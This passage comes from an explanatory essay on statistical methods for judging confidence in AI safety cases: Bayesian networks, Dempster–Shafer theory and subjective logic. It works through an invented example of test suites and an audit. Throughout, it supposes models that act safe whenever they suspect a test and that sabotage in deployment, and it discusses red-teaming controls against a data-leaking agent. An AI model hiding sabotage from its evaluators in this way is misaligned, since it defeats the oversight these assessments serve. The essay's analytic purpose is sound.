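The audit's false alarm rate matters about as much as the shared flaw. It is probably also easier to measure, by running the audit on models nobody has reason to suspect.

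Hobbs and colleagues extend this kind of analysis to factors that affect many parts of a safety case. Their work began after engineers discovered that a safety case already issued relied on a piece of test equipment that had been out of calibration. In their example, a train control system, they recorded who had approved each piece of evidence and when. A program flagged that one reviewer had approved a 29-page report in under three hours. It then reduced confidence in everything else she had approved, which was nearly all the verification reports, and confidence in the top claim fell by 68%. Similarly, doubt about the grading model that Suites A and B share would reduce confidence in the results of both.

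Software will combine several rough estimates, such as "about 80%", into a figure as precise as 73.3662625%, so Hobbs and colleagues look at how much the result changes rather than at the result itself.

A fuller response is to replace an uncertain entry with a distribution, which represents second-order uncertainty within an ordinary probability model. Suppose a developer deliberately builds 20 unsafe models and four of them pass Suite A. Starting from Beta(1, 1), belief about the pass rate becomes Beta(5, 17), with a mean of 0.23 and a central 95% interval from about 0.08 to 0.42. Across that interval, the likelihood ratio for a pass falls from about 12 to 2.4.

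A hierarchical model treats the pass rates on different groups of tests as separate but related quantities, drawn from a common distribution that the model also estimates from the data. Through partial pooling, it pulls the estimate for a group with only a few tests towards the average of the others, and it pulls less as the group grows.

AISI researchers have built software for evaluating AI models this way. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) argue in *HiBayES* that "flat" models, which ignore the grouping, tend to overstate effects and produce overconfident conclusions. They designed the software to work with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation, since a single task for an AI agent can cost hundreds of dollars to run.

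They also criticise safety thresholds that depend on a single score. If a developer should worry once a model answers 25% of a test's questions correctly, it makes little sense to treat 24.9% as harmless and 25.1% as dangerous. A distribution over the model's true rate of correct answers is more useful. With 1,000 independent questions and a uniform prior, the probability that the true rate is above 25% is about 48% for the first score and 54% for the second. The developer can decide in advance how high that probability has to be before acting.

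Hierarchical models can also correct for dependence within a test suite. Many prompts in tests of resistance to attack are variations on the same known weakness, so 100 of them may contain much less information than 100 unrelated prompts. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) describes a model that groups prompts by similarity of meaning and pools the results within each group. The model reduced average errors by 4% to 73%.

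Data can sometimes help choose a model's structure as well as its numbers. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial in which some novices had an AI model's help with laboratory tasks and others had only the internet. The researchers fitted statistical models with and without pooling across five tasks. They chose between the models of individual participants by testing how well each predicted results left out of the fitting. There are too few known cases of sabotage in deployment to choose a structure this way.

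Researchers have also proposed full networks for AI risk. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes combining benchmarks, red teaming and information about attackers in a network, with phishing as a case study. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) represents each risk scenario as a network and draws random samples from it. The nodes can contain continuous distributions, so the output gives probabilities for a range of outcomes.

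### Does a single number hide its footing?

A reported 0.77 could come from measured entries or from guesses, just as the 0.5 in the Beta example could come from many tests or none. Critics say a decision-maker needs to know which.

The standard reply is that a single probability is enough for one decision made now, with no chance to learn more. In *Uncertainty about Probability*, Howard (1988) argues that someone unsure what probability to assign to an event must, to be logically consistent, use the mean of the possible values. If a coin might favour heads or tails and you have no idea which, you should bet on the next toss as though it were fair. Kyburg's *Higher Order Probabilities* (2013), also from the 1980s, argues that an ordinary joint distribution can always replace a probability of probabilities.

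Howard shows that the probability of an event occurring several times depends on more than the mean of the distribution over its rate, and that one failure in a group of nuclear plants can considerably raise the probability of a second. The hidden cause above amounts to a second-order distribution over an unsafe model's pass rate on Suite A, with a 0.1 chance that the rate is 1 and a 0.9 chance that it is 0.111. For one suite, only the mean of 0.2 matters. For two suites just like A, the distribution gives a joint likelihood ratio of 9, whereas a known rate of 0.2 would give 25.

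Even a one-off decision can depend on the spread of an uncertain probability. Mosleh and Bier (1996), in *Uncertainty about probability*, find that the spread can matter whenever the expected outcome is not a linear function of that probability. Suppose that a developer plans 1,000 deployments and a single act of sabotage would be a disaster. If each deployment independently carries a 0.1% risk, the chance of disaster is 63%. If there is instead a 10% chance that the risk is 1% per deployment, and otherwise no risk, the average risk for a single deployment is still 0.1%, but the chance of disaster across all 1,000 is only 10%.

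Developers can also usually run more tests before deciding, and the spread helps them judge whether more testing is worthwhile. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) uses hierarchical Bayesian models to decide when a language model evaluation has enough data, and makes this decision separately for each combination of model and task. So the reply holds only if the assessor keeps the whole model and reports more than the 0.77.

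Pearl thinks the network itself can already represent uncertainty about a probability, which is what the critics want. On his account, a person is unsure of a probability when conditions that are fairly likely to hold would change it a good deal. For example, a football team's chance of winning may depend on whether a star player is suspended, whether the pitch is dry and whether the players get a bonus. The overall probability of a win is 0.53, but it ranges from 0.4 to 0.7 across the possible combinations of these conditions, with a standard deviation of 0.078. Learning that the star will play and that rain is forecast raises the probability to 0.56 and cuts the standard deviation to 0.063. Both the probability and the standard deviation are calculated from the network's own tables, so no extra theory is needed.

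The same method applies to the AI example. Suppose the assessor considers two cases equally likely: either unsafe models never recognise the suites, or one in five does. The results then support a probability of 0.87 in the first case and 0.67 in the second, with a weighted average of 0.75. The assessor can report all three figures.

The answer, however, depends on which conditions the modeller includes. Pearl cites a warning from the statistician Bruno de Finetti that a clever enough choice of conditions can produce any spread around the same probability. The proposed remedy is to count only the direct causes of the event and of the observations, which rules out some irrelevant conditions. For instance, a hidden bell that will ring whenever a coin lands heads shouldn't make anyone less sure that the coin is fair. But a modeller who follows this rule can still miss a cause. An assessor who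 had never heard of evaluation awareness would draw the network without it and get 0.87. Putting distributions on every entry would widen the range around that figure, but as long as the entries for the two suites stayed independent of each other, further passes would keep raising the probability of safety, with no limit at 0.8.

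## Dempster–Shafer theory

In a Bayesian network, an assessor who gives the safety claim a probability of 0.8 must give its negation 0.2. Dempster–Shafer theory drops this requirement. If Suite A supports the claim to degree 0.8 and nothing supports its negation, the assessor can assign a belief of 0.8 to the claim and 0 to its negation, leaving 0.2 uncommitted. The main argument for leaving belief uncommitted is that having no reason to think a model is safe differs from having a reason to think it is unsafe.

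The theory distinguishes Keynes's two urns. If half the balls are known to be white, belief in drawing white and belief in drawing black are both 0.5. If the proportions are unknown, both beliefs are 0 and all the mass is uncommitted.

The statistician Arthur Dempster worked out the underlying mathematics in the 1960s, and Glenn Shafer turned it into a general theory of evidence in a 1976 book. Shafer (2016) recalls in *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence turns 40* that the plan was to keep the word "probability" for objective chances and build a separate theory of belief. Artificial intelligence researchers discovered the book in 1981, when they needed a way for expert systems to reason under uncertainty.

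### Mass, belief and plausibility

The assessor starts by listing possibilities, exactly one of which is true. For the safety claim, these are "safe" and "unsafe". The assessor divides one unit of belief among *sets* of possibilities. The share a set receives is its mass, and the empty set receives 0. The assessor puts mass on the set {safe, unsafe} when the evidence doesn't show how to divide it between the two possibilities.

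Writing *m* for mass, the belief in a set *X* and its plausibility are

Bel(*X*) = the sum of *m*(*Y*) over every set *Y* contained in *X*,

Pl(*X*) = the sum of *m*(*Y*) over every set *Y* that overlaps *X* = 1 − Bel(not *X*).

Belief counts only the mass that supports the claim. Plausibility counts all the mass that doesn't contradict it.

| Source | Mass on safe | Mass on unsafe | Mass on {safe, unsafe} | Belief in safe | Plausibility of safe |
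|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suite A | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Suite B | 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Audit C | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |

In *Response to the Discussion of Belief Functions* (1992), Shafer rejects the interpretation of belief and plausibility as the lowest and highest probabilities that the claim could have. The arithmetic allows this reading, but he explains that the name "belief function" was meant to prevent it.

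### The unreliable witness

Shafer's own interpretation relies on a comparison with witnesses. In *Probability judgement* (2016), he imagines that his friend Betty, who is reliable with probability 0.9, reports that a limb has fallen on his car. If she is reliable, the limb fell, and if not, it may or may not have fallen, since unreliable people are sometimes right. Her report therefore justifies a belief of 0.9 that the limb fell and a belief of 0 that it didn't.

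The 0.9 is an ordinary probability about Betty, not about the limb. It comes from experience with similar witnesses, whatever they testified about. The strength of other evidence, such as a vivid memory or a well-kept financial ledger, is likewise judged by comparison with past evidence that seemed equally trustworthy.

On this reading, Suite A's 0.8 is the probability that its result can be relied on to establish that the model is safe. This probability is hard to estimate because nobody has a long record of examining models' internals and then finding out which were saboteurs. An auditor who has seen hundreds of ledgers, by contrast, has some basis for judging the next one.

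### Dempster's rule

Suppose that a second friend, Sally, is also reliable with probability 0.9 and independently reports the fallen limb. The limb fell if at least one of them is reliable, so belief rises to 1 − 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.99. George Hooper, an English bishop, published this rule for testimony in 1699. Applied to the two test suites, it gives

1 − 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.94,

with 0.06 uncommitted.

If Betty says that a limb fell and Sally says that none did, we can rule out the case in which both are reliable, which had a probability of 0.81. That leaves 0.09 for Betty alone being reliable, 0.09 for Sally alone and 0.01 for neither. Rescaling these to sum to one gives a belief of 9/19 that a limb fell, 9/19 that none did, and 1/19 uncommitted.

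Dempster's rule generalises this reasoning. The assessor multiplies every mass from one source by every mass from the other and assigns each product to the overlap of the two sets. For Suite A and Audit C, the products are:

| | Audit C: unsafe, 0.6 | Audit C: {safe, unsafe}, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| **Suite A: safe, 0.8** | 0.48, contradictory | 0.32 to safe |
| **Suite A: {safe, unsafe}, 0.2** | 0.12 to unsafe | 0.08 to {safe, unsafe} |

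"Safe" and "unsafe" don't overlap, so the assessor discards the 0.48. The other three products add up to 0.52. Dividing each by 0.52 gives a belief of 0.62 in safe, a belief of 0.23 in unsafe, and 0.15 uncommitted. In general, if *K* is the total contradictory mass,

*m*(*X*) = (the sum of *m*₁(*Y*) × *m*₂(*Z*) over all pairs whose overlap is *X*) / (1 − *K*).

The order in which the assessor combines the sources makes no difference. The results for the invented example are:

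| Evidence combined | Belief in safe | Belief in unsafe | Uncommitted | Discarded before rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.94 | 0 | 0.06 | 0 |
| A and C | 0.62 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.48 |
| A, B and C | 0.86 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.56 |

The last column is worth reporting because the other three don't show how badly the sources disagreed. For example, adding an audit that contradicts Suite A lowers the uncommitted mass from 0.2 to 0.15. The rescaling is the most disputed part of the theory. Lotfi Zadeh's example of two disagreeing doctors led other researchers to propose rival rules.

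### How close this is to Bayes

The Bayesian network gave a probability of 0.87 when it treated the three results as independent, very close to the belief of 0.86 here. The two are close because a support of 0.8 acts like a likelihood ratio of 5. Suite A gives "safe" a plausibility of 1 and "unsafe" a plausibility of 0.2, and 1/0.2 is 5.

Shafer measures the strength of a support *p* as −log(1 − *p*), so a support of 0.8 has strength log 5. When two sources agree, he adds their strengths, which amounts to multiplying likelihood ratios. He calls this measure "weight of evidence", but it differs from Keynes's weight, which grows whether the evidence supports a hypothesis or counts against it.

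The link also holds when sources conflict. Under Dempster's rule the plausibilities of single possibilities multiply, apart from the rescaling. This follows from a more general result that Pichon (2025), in *Combination of belief functions*, sets out. Rescaling divides both plausibilities by the same number, so it leaves their ratio alone. Before rescaling, the three sources together give

Pl(safe) = 1 × 1 × 0.4 = 0.4 and Pl(unsafe) = 0.2 × 0.3 × 1 = 0.06.

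Their ratio is 6.67, the same as the Bayesian odds from a prior of 0.5. The two agree partly because the Bayesian example took its pass rates from the uncommitted masses. Still, with only two possibilities, Dempster's rule gives much the same result as Bayes' theorem, while also showing how much belief remains uncommitted.

That record is lost if even one source leaves no mass uncommitted. Suppose the assessor treats a base rate of 0.9 for safety as a fourth source, with masses of 0.9 for safe, 0.1 for unsafe and nothing uncommitted. Combining it with the other three gives 0.98 for safe and 0.02 for unsafe, so the uncommitted mass is zero however uncertain the base rate was.

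### Choosing the possibilities

With more than two possibilities, the theory can express things that a single number for "safe" can't. Shafer used it to work out which part of a house in Kansas was built first. He had five pieces of evidence that bore on different questions. One suggested that an inside partition had once been an outside wall, and another that the concrete under the partition was part of the floor. Shafer listed seven possible combinations of answers. For each piece of evidence, he identified the set of combinations it favoured and gave that support a strength, ranging from 0.08 to 0.98. Dempster's rule gave a belief of 0.98 that the concrete section was built first. A Bayesian analysis also gave 0.98, but Shafer chose the inputs to both, so their agreement doesn't show that either was accurate.

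How we divide the possibilities can change the answer completely. Suppose we split "unsafe" into open saboteurs, which misbehave even in tests, and hidden saboteurs, which behave well whenever they suspect a test. Suppose also that passing a behavioural suite is evidence only against open sabotage. Together, Suites A and B then assign a mass of 0.94 to {safe, hidden saboteur}, while Audit C assigns 0.6 to {open saboteur, hidden saboteur}. The sets overlap at "hidden saboteur", so the evidence does not conflict, and the product, 0.94 × 0.6 = 0.56, goes to that possibility.

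Belief that the model is safe is now 0, down from 0.86, and the plausibility that it is safe is 0.4. The 0.56 that the assessor previously discarded as a contradiction is now the main finding. This version is too harsh if the suites sometimes catch hidden saboteurs, because some of the suites' mass should then go to "safe" alone. The two calculations give the three sources the same strengths and differ only in what the sources are taken to support.

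### Distinct evidence and discounting

Shafer allows Dempster's rule only for belief functions "based on entirely distinct bodies of evidence", and requires a list of possibilities detailed enough to capture how those bodies of evidence interact. Destercke and Dubois, in *Idempotent merging of Belief Functions*, likewise restrict the rule to sources that assessors can consider independent and reliable. Researchers have proposed more cautious rules for sources whose dependence is unknown.

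Critics complained that the theory gave no definition for checking whether evidence is independent. The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld pointed out that Bayesians at least have methods for deciding whether data are independent. Shafer replied that Bayesians also rely on an intuitive judgement of independence when they decide to apply those methods. The reply is fair, but a Bayesian network makes the assessor decide whether to draw an arrow between two results, whereas someone using Dempster's rule can multiply two masses without considering whether the results are independent.

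Shafer handles a flaw shared by several pieces of evidence much as a Bayesian network handles a hidden common cause. If Betty and Sally both report hearing a burglar, they may both have heard a dog instead. The assessor should therefore treat whether a dog was there as a separate question, with its own evidence, and then combine that evidence with each witness's reliability.

In the AI example, the grading model shared by Suites A and B corresponds to the dog. The assessor can allow for it by discounting, which moves part of a source's committed mass to "unknown", the set of all possibilities. A discount rate of *d* multiplies each committed mass by (1 − *d*) and adds the rest to that set.

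Suppose the assessor has a further doubt, not yet included in the original figures, and thinks there is a 25% chance that the grader's results are worthless. Discounting each suite separately lowers A's support from 0.8 to 0.6 and B's from 0.7 to 0.525. Together they then give 0.81. But this treats the grader as though it could fail for one suite and work for the other. If the same fault affects both, the assessor should combine the suites first and discount the result, which gives

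0.75 × 0.94 = 0.705.

Adding Audit C lowers belief in safety to 0.49, with 0.31 assigned to unsafe and 0.20 uncommitted. Belief in safety was originally 0.86, so one moderate doubt, counted once and where it applies, reduces it by nearly half.

### Making a decision

Suppose a developer will release the model only if the probability of sabotage is below 10%. The three original sources give "unsafe" a belief of 0.08 and a plausibility of 0.14, so the rule doesn't yet determine whether to release the model.

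Philippe Smets proposed reasoning with the masses and converting them to probabilities only when someone has to act. The conversion divides each mass equally among the possibilities in its set. Smets called the result a pignistic probability, from the Latin *pignus*, a stake in a bet. Here half of the uncommitted mass of 0.055 goes to each side, giving 0.89 for safe and 0.11 for unsafe, so the developer should not release.

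The result depends on when the sources are converted to probabilities. Converting each one before combining them would give probabilities of safety of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.2. Treating these as independent evidence and multiplying their odds gives odds of 12.75 to 1, or a probability of 0.93. The risk of sabotage would then appear to be 7%, low enough for release, without any new evidence.

The result of equal division also depends on how the assessor lists the possibilities. For an unexamined model, the pignistic probability of safety is 1/2 if the list is "safe" and "unsafe", but 1/3 if it is "safe", "open saboteur" and "hidden saboteur". This effect is small once most of the mass is committed and largest when there is hardly any evidence, which is when a developer most needs to know what to assume.

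### Safety arguments

The calculations so far concern several sources that bear directly on one claim. Safety engineers have also adapted the theory to calculate confidence through the steps of a safety case, which lead from lower claims to higher ones. *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (Guiochet, Do Hoang and Kaâniche, 2015) reports that engineers commonly justify using the theory by arguing that probability theory doesn't separate ignorance from chance.

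*Support for Argument Structures Review and Assessment* (Cyra and Górski, 2011) lets reviewers use words instead of numbers. A reviewer first decides whether a statement is acceptable, tolerable, opposable or rejectable, then picks one of six levels of confidence in that decision. If the scales are evenly spaced, "with high confidence tolerable" becomes a belief of 0.4 and a disbelief of 0.2, with 0.4 uncommitted.

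The calculation at each step depends on how the premises support the conclusion. Two premises of the control safety case, for example, were that the red team was strong enough and that the controls work as well in real use as in the test. Suppose that together these are enough to show that the AI agent will not leak data. If the red team was weak, the agent might still never leak anything, so a false premise removes the support for the conclusion without counting against it. For this kind of step, Cyra and Górski multiply the beliefs in the premises by the belief in the inference itself. With made-up beliefs of 0.8 and 0.9 in the premises and 0.95 in the inference,

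Bel = 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.68 and Pl = 1.

The remaining 0.32 is uncommitted. This resembles the lower limit that Nešić and colleagues calculate, and neither requires guessing what happens when a premise fails.

Cyra and Górski use a different formula when each premise is also *necessary* for the conclusion. Suppose the reviewer's disbelief is 0.1 in the premise about the red team and 0.05 in the premise about the controls. The plausibility of the conclusion would then be

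Pl = 1 − 0.95 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.95) = 0.86,

which means a disbelief of 0.14. Choosing this formula by mistake would turn doubts about the red team into evidence that the agent will leak. Two other formulas cover premises that each support part of a conclusion, where the method takes a weighted average, and separate arguments for the same conclusion, where it uses a variant of Dempster's rule.

Cyra and Górski tested three of the four formulas on master's students and kept 24 questionnaires for analysis. The formulas' results differed from the students' judgements by about one level on the confidence scale, roughly as much as students' own answers varied when they repeated a question. This is some evidence that the formulas match how people reason, but Cyra and Górski had used the same answers to calibrate the scales. Matching the students' judgements also doesn't show that those judgements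 were right.

Other groups divide the steps differently. Bloomfield and Rushby describe Ayoub and colleagues as using a standard Dempster–Shafer rule for alternative arguments and weighted mixing where the premises cover separate parts of a claim. In *Safety Case Confidence Propagation Based on Dempster-Shafer theory* (2019), Wang, Guiochet and colleagues carry confidence up through a safety case drawn as a diagram of goals. They developed new rules for complementary or redundant premises, according to *Safety arguments and confidence quantification*, a summary by LAAS, the French laboratory behind the work. An earlier application, *Modelling Confidence in Railway Safety Case* (2018), took its parameters from a survey of safety experts. NASA researchers Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway have constructed counterexamples to several methods of this kind.

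### Does the theory suit logical steps?

Bloomfield and Rushby accept that belief functions are a plausible way to assess how well evidence supports a claim, but they object to using them for the higher steps of the argument, which consist of logical reasoning. In their view, these methods use one calculation for three tasks: checking that the argument is logically sound, weighing the objections to it, and measuring its strength. They would do these separately, and calculate confidence only after resolving the objections and establishing soundness.

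Cyra and Górski allow a counterargument to remain in the finished case and lower the confidence in the case's conclusion. Bloomfield and Rushby would require somebody to resolve the alarm in Audit C before calculating anything. Resolving it first is better if an investigation can establish whether the alarm was false. If it can't, the developer still has to decide whether to release the model, and weighing the alarm against the tests is one way to decide.

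The best answer to the objection about logic is in an earlier paper, *Confidence assessment in safety argument structure* (Idmessaoud, Dubois and Guiochet, 2024). It writes the relation between premises and conclusion as logical expressions and assigns masses to each one. In the data-leak example, one expression would be "if both premises are true, the agent will not leak". A separate expression could cover what follows if the premises are false, and the assessor can give it no support. Logic then determines what follows from the premises, and the masses represent doubt about the premises and the rules connecting them to the conclusion. This seems to answer the objection that belief functions misrepresent logical steps, but it leaves open whether an argument with unresolved objections should get a confidence figure at all.

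The extra detail takes time to provide. *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (Diemert and Weber, 2026) estimates that the method of Idmessaoud and colleagues would take 26 hours for an argument with about 350 nodes, compared with 14 hours for a simplified Bayesian network. Cyra and Górski had expected Dempster–Shafer methods to be much easier to apply than Bayesian ones. But most of the estimated gap comes from assuming that reviewers spend five minutes choosing a decision for each piece of evidence and another five choosing a confidence level. If they made both judgements together in five minutes, the estimate would fall to about 15 hours.

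Some developers of these methods also doubt the numbers that go into them. *A qualitative counterpart of belief functions with application to uncertainty propagation* says these are often "a naive encoding of qualitative expert inputs", and proposes a version of the theory without numbers. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) reports that researchers switched from a Dempster–Shafer method to another kind of logic partly because multiplying fractions distorted confidence as it passed up the argument. In an argument with ten steps in a row, each passing on 95% of the belief below it, fully believed evidence gives the top claim a belief of only 0.60, even if nobody can name a specific fault in any step.

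## Subjective logic

The computer scientist Audun Jøsang introduced subjective logic in 1997. It adds a base rate to the masses of Dempster–Shafer theory and ties the masses to counts of observations. Jøsang holds that anyone who states a degree of belief should also state how uncertain it is and track that uncertainty through every step of an argument. His book *Subjective Logic* aims for conclusions that reflect the ignorance in their inputs. In a safety case, this would let someone who reads only the top claim see how much evidence is still missing.

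### Opinions

An opinion about a claim consists of four numbers: belief *b* that it is true, disbelief *d* (belief that it is false), uncertainty *u* and a base rate *a*. The first three sum to one. When somebody needs a single figure, the base rate determines how much of the uncertainty counts in the claim's favour:

projected probability = *b* + *a* × *u*.

Suite A's opinion is (0.8, 0, 0.2), in the order belief, disbelief, uncertainty. With a base rate of 0.5, its projected probability is 0.9. An assessor with no evidence holds the opinion (0, 0, 1), and its projected probability is the base rate. If uncertainty is 0, the opinion is an ordinary probability. Jøsang calls such opinions "dogmatic" and thinks they make little sense for real situations, where nobody can be certain of a probability.

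Opinions also correspond to Beta distributions. Jøsang, in *A Logic for Uncertain Probabilities* (2001), converts *r* favourable and *s* unfavourable observations into an opinion. The general form of the conversion adds a constant *W* to the number of observations, for a total of *T* = *r* + *s* + *W*. Each part of the opinion is a share of that total:

*b* = *r*/*T*, *d* = *s*/*T* and *u* = *W*/*T*.

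The constant *W*, usually 2, sets how quickly uncertainty falls as observations come in. The matching distribution is Beta(*r* + *aW*, *s* + (1 − *a*)*W*), and its mean is the projected probability. The two assessors who both gave 0.5 in the earlier Beta example would now give different answers, (0, 0, 1) for the one with no tests and (0.49, 0.49, 0.02) for the one who saw 49 successes and 49 failures.

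The conversion also works backwards, since *r* = *Wb*/*u* and *s* = *Wd*/*u*. Each source in the invented example is then equivalent to a small number of observations:

| Source | Opinion | Projected probability | Equivalent evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suite A | (0.8, 0, 0.2) | 0.90 | 8 favourable observations |
| Suite B | (0.7, 0, 0.3) | 0.85 | 4.67 favourable observations |
| Audit C | (0, 0.6, 0.4) | 0.20 | 3 unfavourable observations |

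### Steps in an argument

When a conclusion requires two independent premises to hold, the assessor combines the opinions on them by conjunction. In Jøsang's 2001 version, the beliefs multiply, the disbelief is *d*₁ + *d*₂ − *d*₁*d*₂, and the remainder is uncertainty. Suppose the opinion that a red team was strong enough is (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), and the opinion that the controls work as well in real use as in the test is (0.9, 0.05, 0.05). The opinion that both hold is then (0.72, 0.145, 0.135). Its projected probability is 0.79, the product of the premises' projected probabilities.

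Conditional deduction takes the assessor from a premise to a conclusion that doesn't follow with certainty. It requires two further opinions, one about the conclusion if the premise is true and one if it is false. When the opinion about the premise contains no uncertainty, the result is a weighted average of the two. Suppose belief that the red team was strong enough is 0.9 and disbelief is 0.1. If it was strong enough, the opinion that the AI agent will not leak data is (0.95, 0, 0.05). The result depends on what a weak red team would imply:

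- If a weak red team tells us nothing about leaks, the second opinion is (0, 0, 1), and the conclusion is (0.855, 0, 0.145).
- If a weak red team meant that the agent would certainly leak, the second opinion would be (0, 1, 0), and the conclusion would be (0.855, 0.1, 0.045).

Cyra and Górski handled the same distinction with separate formulas. Here the assessor states it as an opinion that a reviewer can question.

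Trust discounting handles doubtful sources by applying the discounting of Dempster–Shafer theory, with the assessor's belief that the source is reliable as the multiplier. Jøsang gives the example of a judge who hears three witnesses, each of whom holds the opinion (0.9, 0, 0.1) about the same statement. The judge's belief in the first witness's reliability is 0.9. She distrusts the second, and knows almost nothing about the third, in whom her belief is 0.1. After discounting, the testimonies give beliefs of 0.81, 0 and 0.09, which combine to 0.81. The distrusted witness has no effect, because distrust makes the judge ignore the testimony rather than believe the opposite.

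Some of these operations only approximate the exact calculation with distributions. When Jøsang applied conjunction to two completely uncertain opinions, the result had the correct average, 0.25, but its distribution differed from the exact one. The final *u* of a long argument is therefore a rough guide to how widely the probability might range. *Reasoning under uncertainty* develops alternative deduction operators whose uncertainty matches the spread of the exact distribution, and checks them with simulations.

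### Fusing the three sources

Fusion combines several opinions about the same claim. Jøsang (2007), in *Cumulative and Averaging Fission of Beliefs*, compares it to two sensors watching one process. If they watch at different times, their observations are separate and the assessor should add them, which is cumulative fusion. If they watch at the same time, the assessor should average them. For two opinions, both rules give

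*b* = (*b*₁*u*₂ + *b*₂*u*₁) / *k*,

with the same formula for disbelief. In cumulative fusion *k* = *u*₁ + *u*₂ − *u*₁*u*₂ and the new uncertainty is *u*₁*u*₂/*k*. In averaging fusion *k* = *u*₁ + *u*₂ and the new uncertainty is 2*u*₁*u*₂/*k*.

For Suites A and B, the numerator is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38. Dividing by 0.44 gives a cumulative belief of 0.86, and dividing by 0.5 gives an average belief of 0.76. The counts give the same answers. For the cumulative belief, adding 8 and 4.67 gives 12.67 favourable observations, and 12.67/14.67 is 0.86.

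| Sources | Rule | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Projected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Cumulative | 0.86 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.93 |
| A and B | Averaging | 0.76 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.88 |
| A and C | Cumulative | 0.62 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| A, B and C | Cumulative | 0.72 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| A and B averaged, then C | Averaging, then cumulative | 0.56 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.65 |

*Multi-Source Fusion Operations in Subjective Logic* (2018) covers further rules, including weighted fusion, which averages the sources and gives more weight to the more confident ones. Jøsang's "fission" reverses fusion. For example, an assessor who learns that Suite B was worthless can subtract its 4.67 observations from the total for all three sources, leaving the result for A and C.

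Suites A and B share a grading model, and discounting can represent doubt about it. If belief in the grader's reliability is 0.75, the joint opinion from the two suites changes from (0.86, 0, 0.14) to (0.65, 0, 0.35). Adding Audit C then gives (0.42, 0.35, 0.23), so belief in safety is 0.42, compared with 0.72 without discounting.

Subjective logic keeps the base rate separate from the fused evidence. In Dempster–Shafer theory, entering a base rate of 0.9 as a fourth source removed all the uncommitted mass. In subjective logic, the fused opinion remains (0.72, 0.17, 0.11), and changing the base rate from 0.5 to 0.9 only raises the projected probability from 0.77 to 0.82. Bayes' theorem would give 0.98 with a prior of 0.9 and the three results taken as independent. Subjective logic gives a much lower probability because the base rate has the weight of only two observations when *W* is 2. That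 weight may suit a guess, but it is too low for a base rate that comes from long experience with similar systems.

### Where the rule parts from Dempster's

For A and C, cumulative fusion and Dempster's rule both give 8/13 for safe, 3/13 for unsafe and 2/13 uncommitted. For A and B, Dempster's rule gives a belief of 0.94, while cumulative fusion gives 0.86.

Before rescaling, Dempster's rule computes the belief that a model is safe as *b*₁*u*₂ + *u*₁*b*₂ + *b*₁*b*₂. Cumulative fusion differs only in omitting *b*₁*b*₂ from belief and *d*₁*d*₂ from disbelief. For A and C, the two rules agree because both products are zero: C has no belief and A has no disbelief. For A and B, *b*₁*b*₂ is 0.56, so Dempster's rule gives a belief of (0.38 + 0.56)/1 = 0.94 and cumulative fusion gives 0.38/0.44 = 0.86.

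In *Can we trust subjective logic for information fusion?*, Dezert, Tchamova and colleagues (2014) call this omission illogical. They argue that two sources that both support a claim agree about it, so the product of their beliefs should support it too. They advise against using subjective logic for fusion.

Their objection is right if a belief of 0.8 is the chance that a witness is reliable, as in Shafer's comparison. But if 0.8 stands for eight observations, combining two sources means adding their observations, and the product doesn't apply. Jøsang makes this point with two sources that each give a belief of 0.90. Cumulative fusion gives 0.947 and Dempster's rule gives 0.99. A belief of 0.90 stands for 18 favourable observations, so the two sources have 36 together, whereas a belief of 0.99 would require 198.

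An assessor therefore has to decide what Suite A's 0.8 means before choosing a rule. The comparison with witnesses fits better if the 0.8 mostly reflects doubt about whether the grader works, while counting fits better if it reflects how short the suite is.

Dezert and colleagues also point out that a belief and a plausibility can't determine the full shape of a distribution, and that Jøsang's conversion to Beta distributions has changed over the years. The 1997 version amounts to *W* = 1, which would make Suite A worth four observations instead of eight. The choice of *W* affects how much belief an assessor gets from a given number of tests, but it doesn't affect the table above, because *W* cancels out in fusion when every source uses the same value.

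### Opinions about every inference

*Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) applies subjective logic to a whole safety argument. It assigns an opinion to each claim, assumption and piece of evidence, and it assigns each inference the two conditional opinions that deduction requires.

In their example, the top claim holds only if two lower claims both hold. For the first, they fuse two lines of support, one of which has no evidence yet and so has the opinion (0, 0, 1). Either of two safety measures would be enough for the second. Every inference has the opinion (0.95, 0, 0.05) if its premise is true and (0, 1, 0) if the premise is false.

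| Opinions about the three pieces of evidence | Top claim |
|---|---|
| All (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) |
| All (1, 0, 0) | (0.86, 0, 0.14) |
| (0.9, 0, 0.1), (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | (0.74, 0.05, 0.21) |

In the second row, which is the most useful, the evidence is perfect, but the top claim still has an uncertainty of 0.14, which comes from the 0.05 attached to each inference. Someone who wants more confidence would have to justify the inferences better, because further testing couldn't help. Long arguments still end up with low belief, as in Dempster–Shafer methods, but a reviewer can trace the loss to particular steps.

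The choice of (0, 1, 0) for false premises is more questionable. It treats every premise as necessary, which Herd and colleagues do to be conservative. In the data-leak example, doubts about the red team would then count against the agent, as they do under Cyra and Górski's formula for necessary premises.

Herd and colleagues also test how much the top claim depends on an assumption. Lower confidence in the assumption lowers belief in the claim and widens its distribution. However, the case they label "full uncertainty" gives the assumption a disbelief of 1, which means that somebody has rejected it, not that nobody has examined it.

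They acknowledge that real arguments often violate the independence assumption behind cumulative fusion and conjunction, for instance when several metrics rely on the same dataset or AI model. Suites A and B are an example. Larger arguments also require someone to supply many more conditional opinions.

### Updating confidence during use

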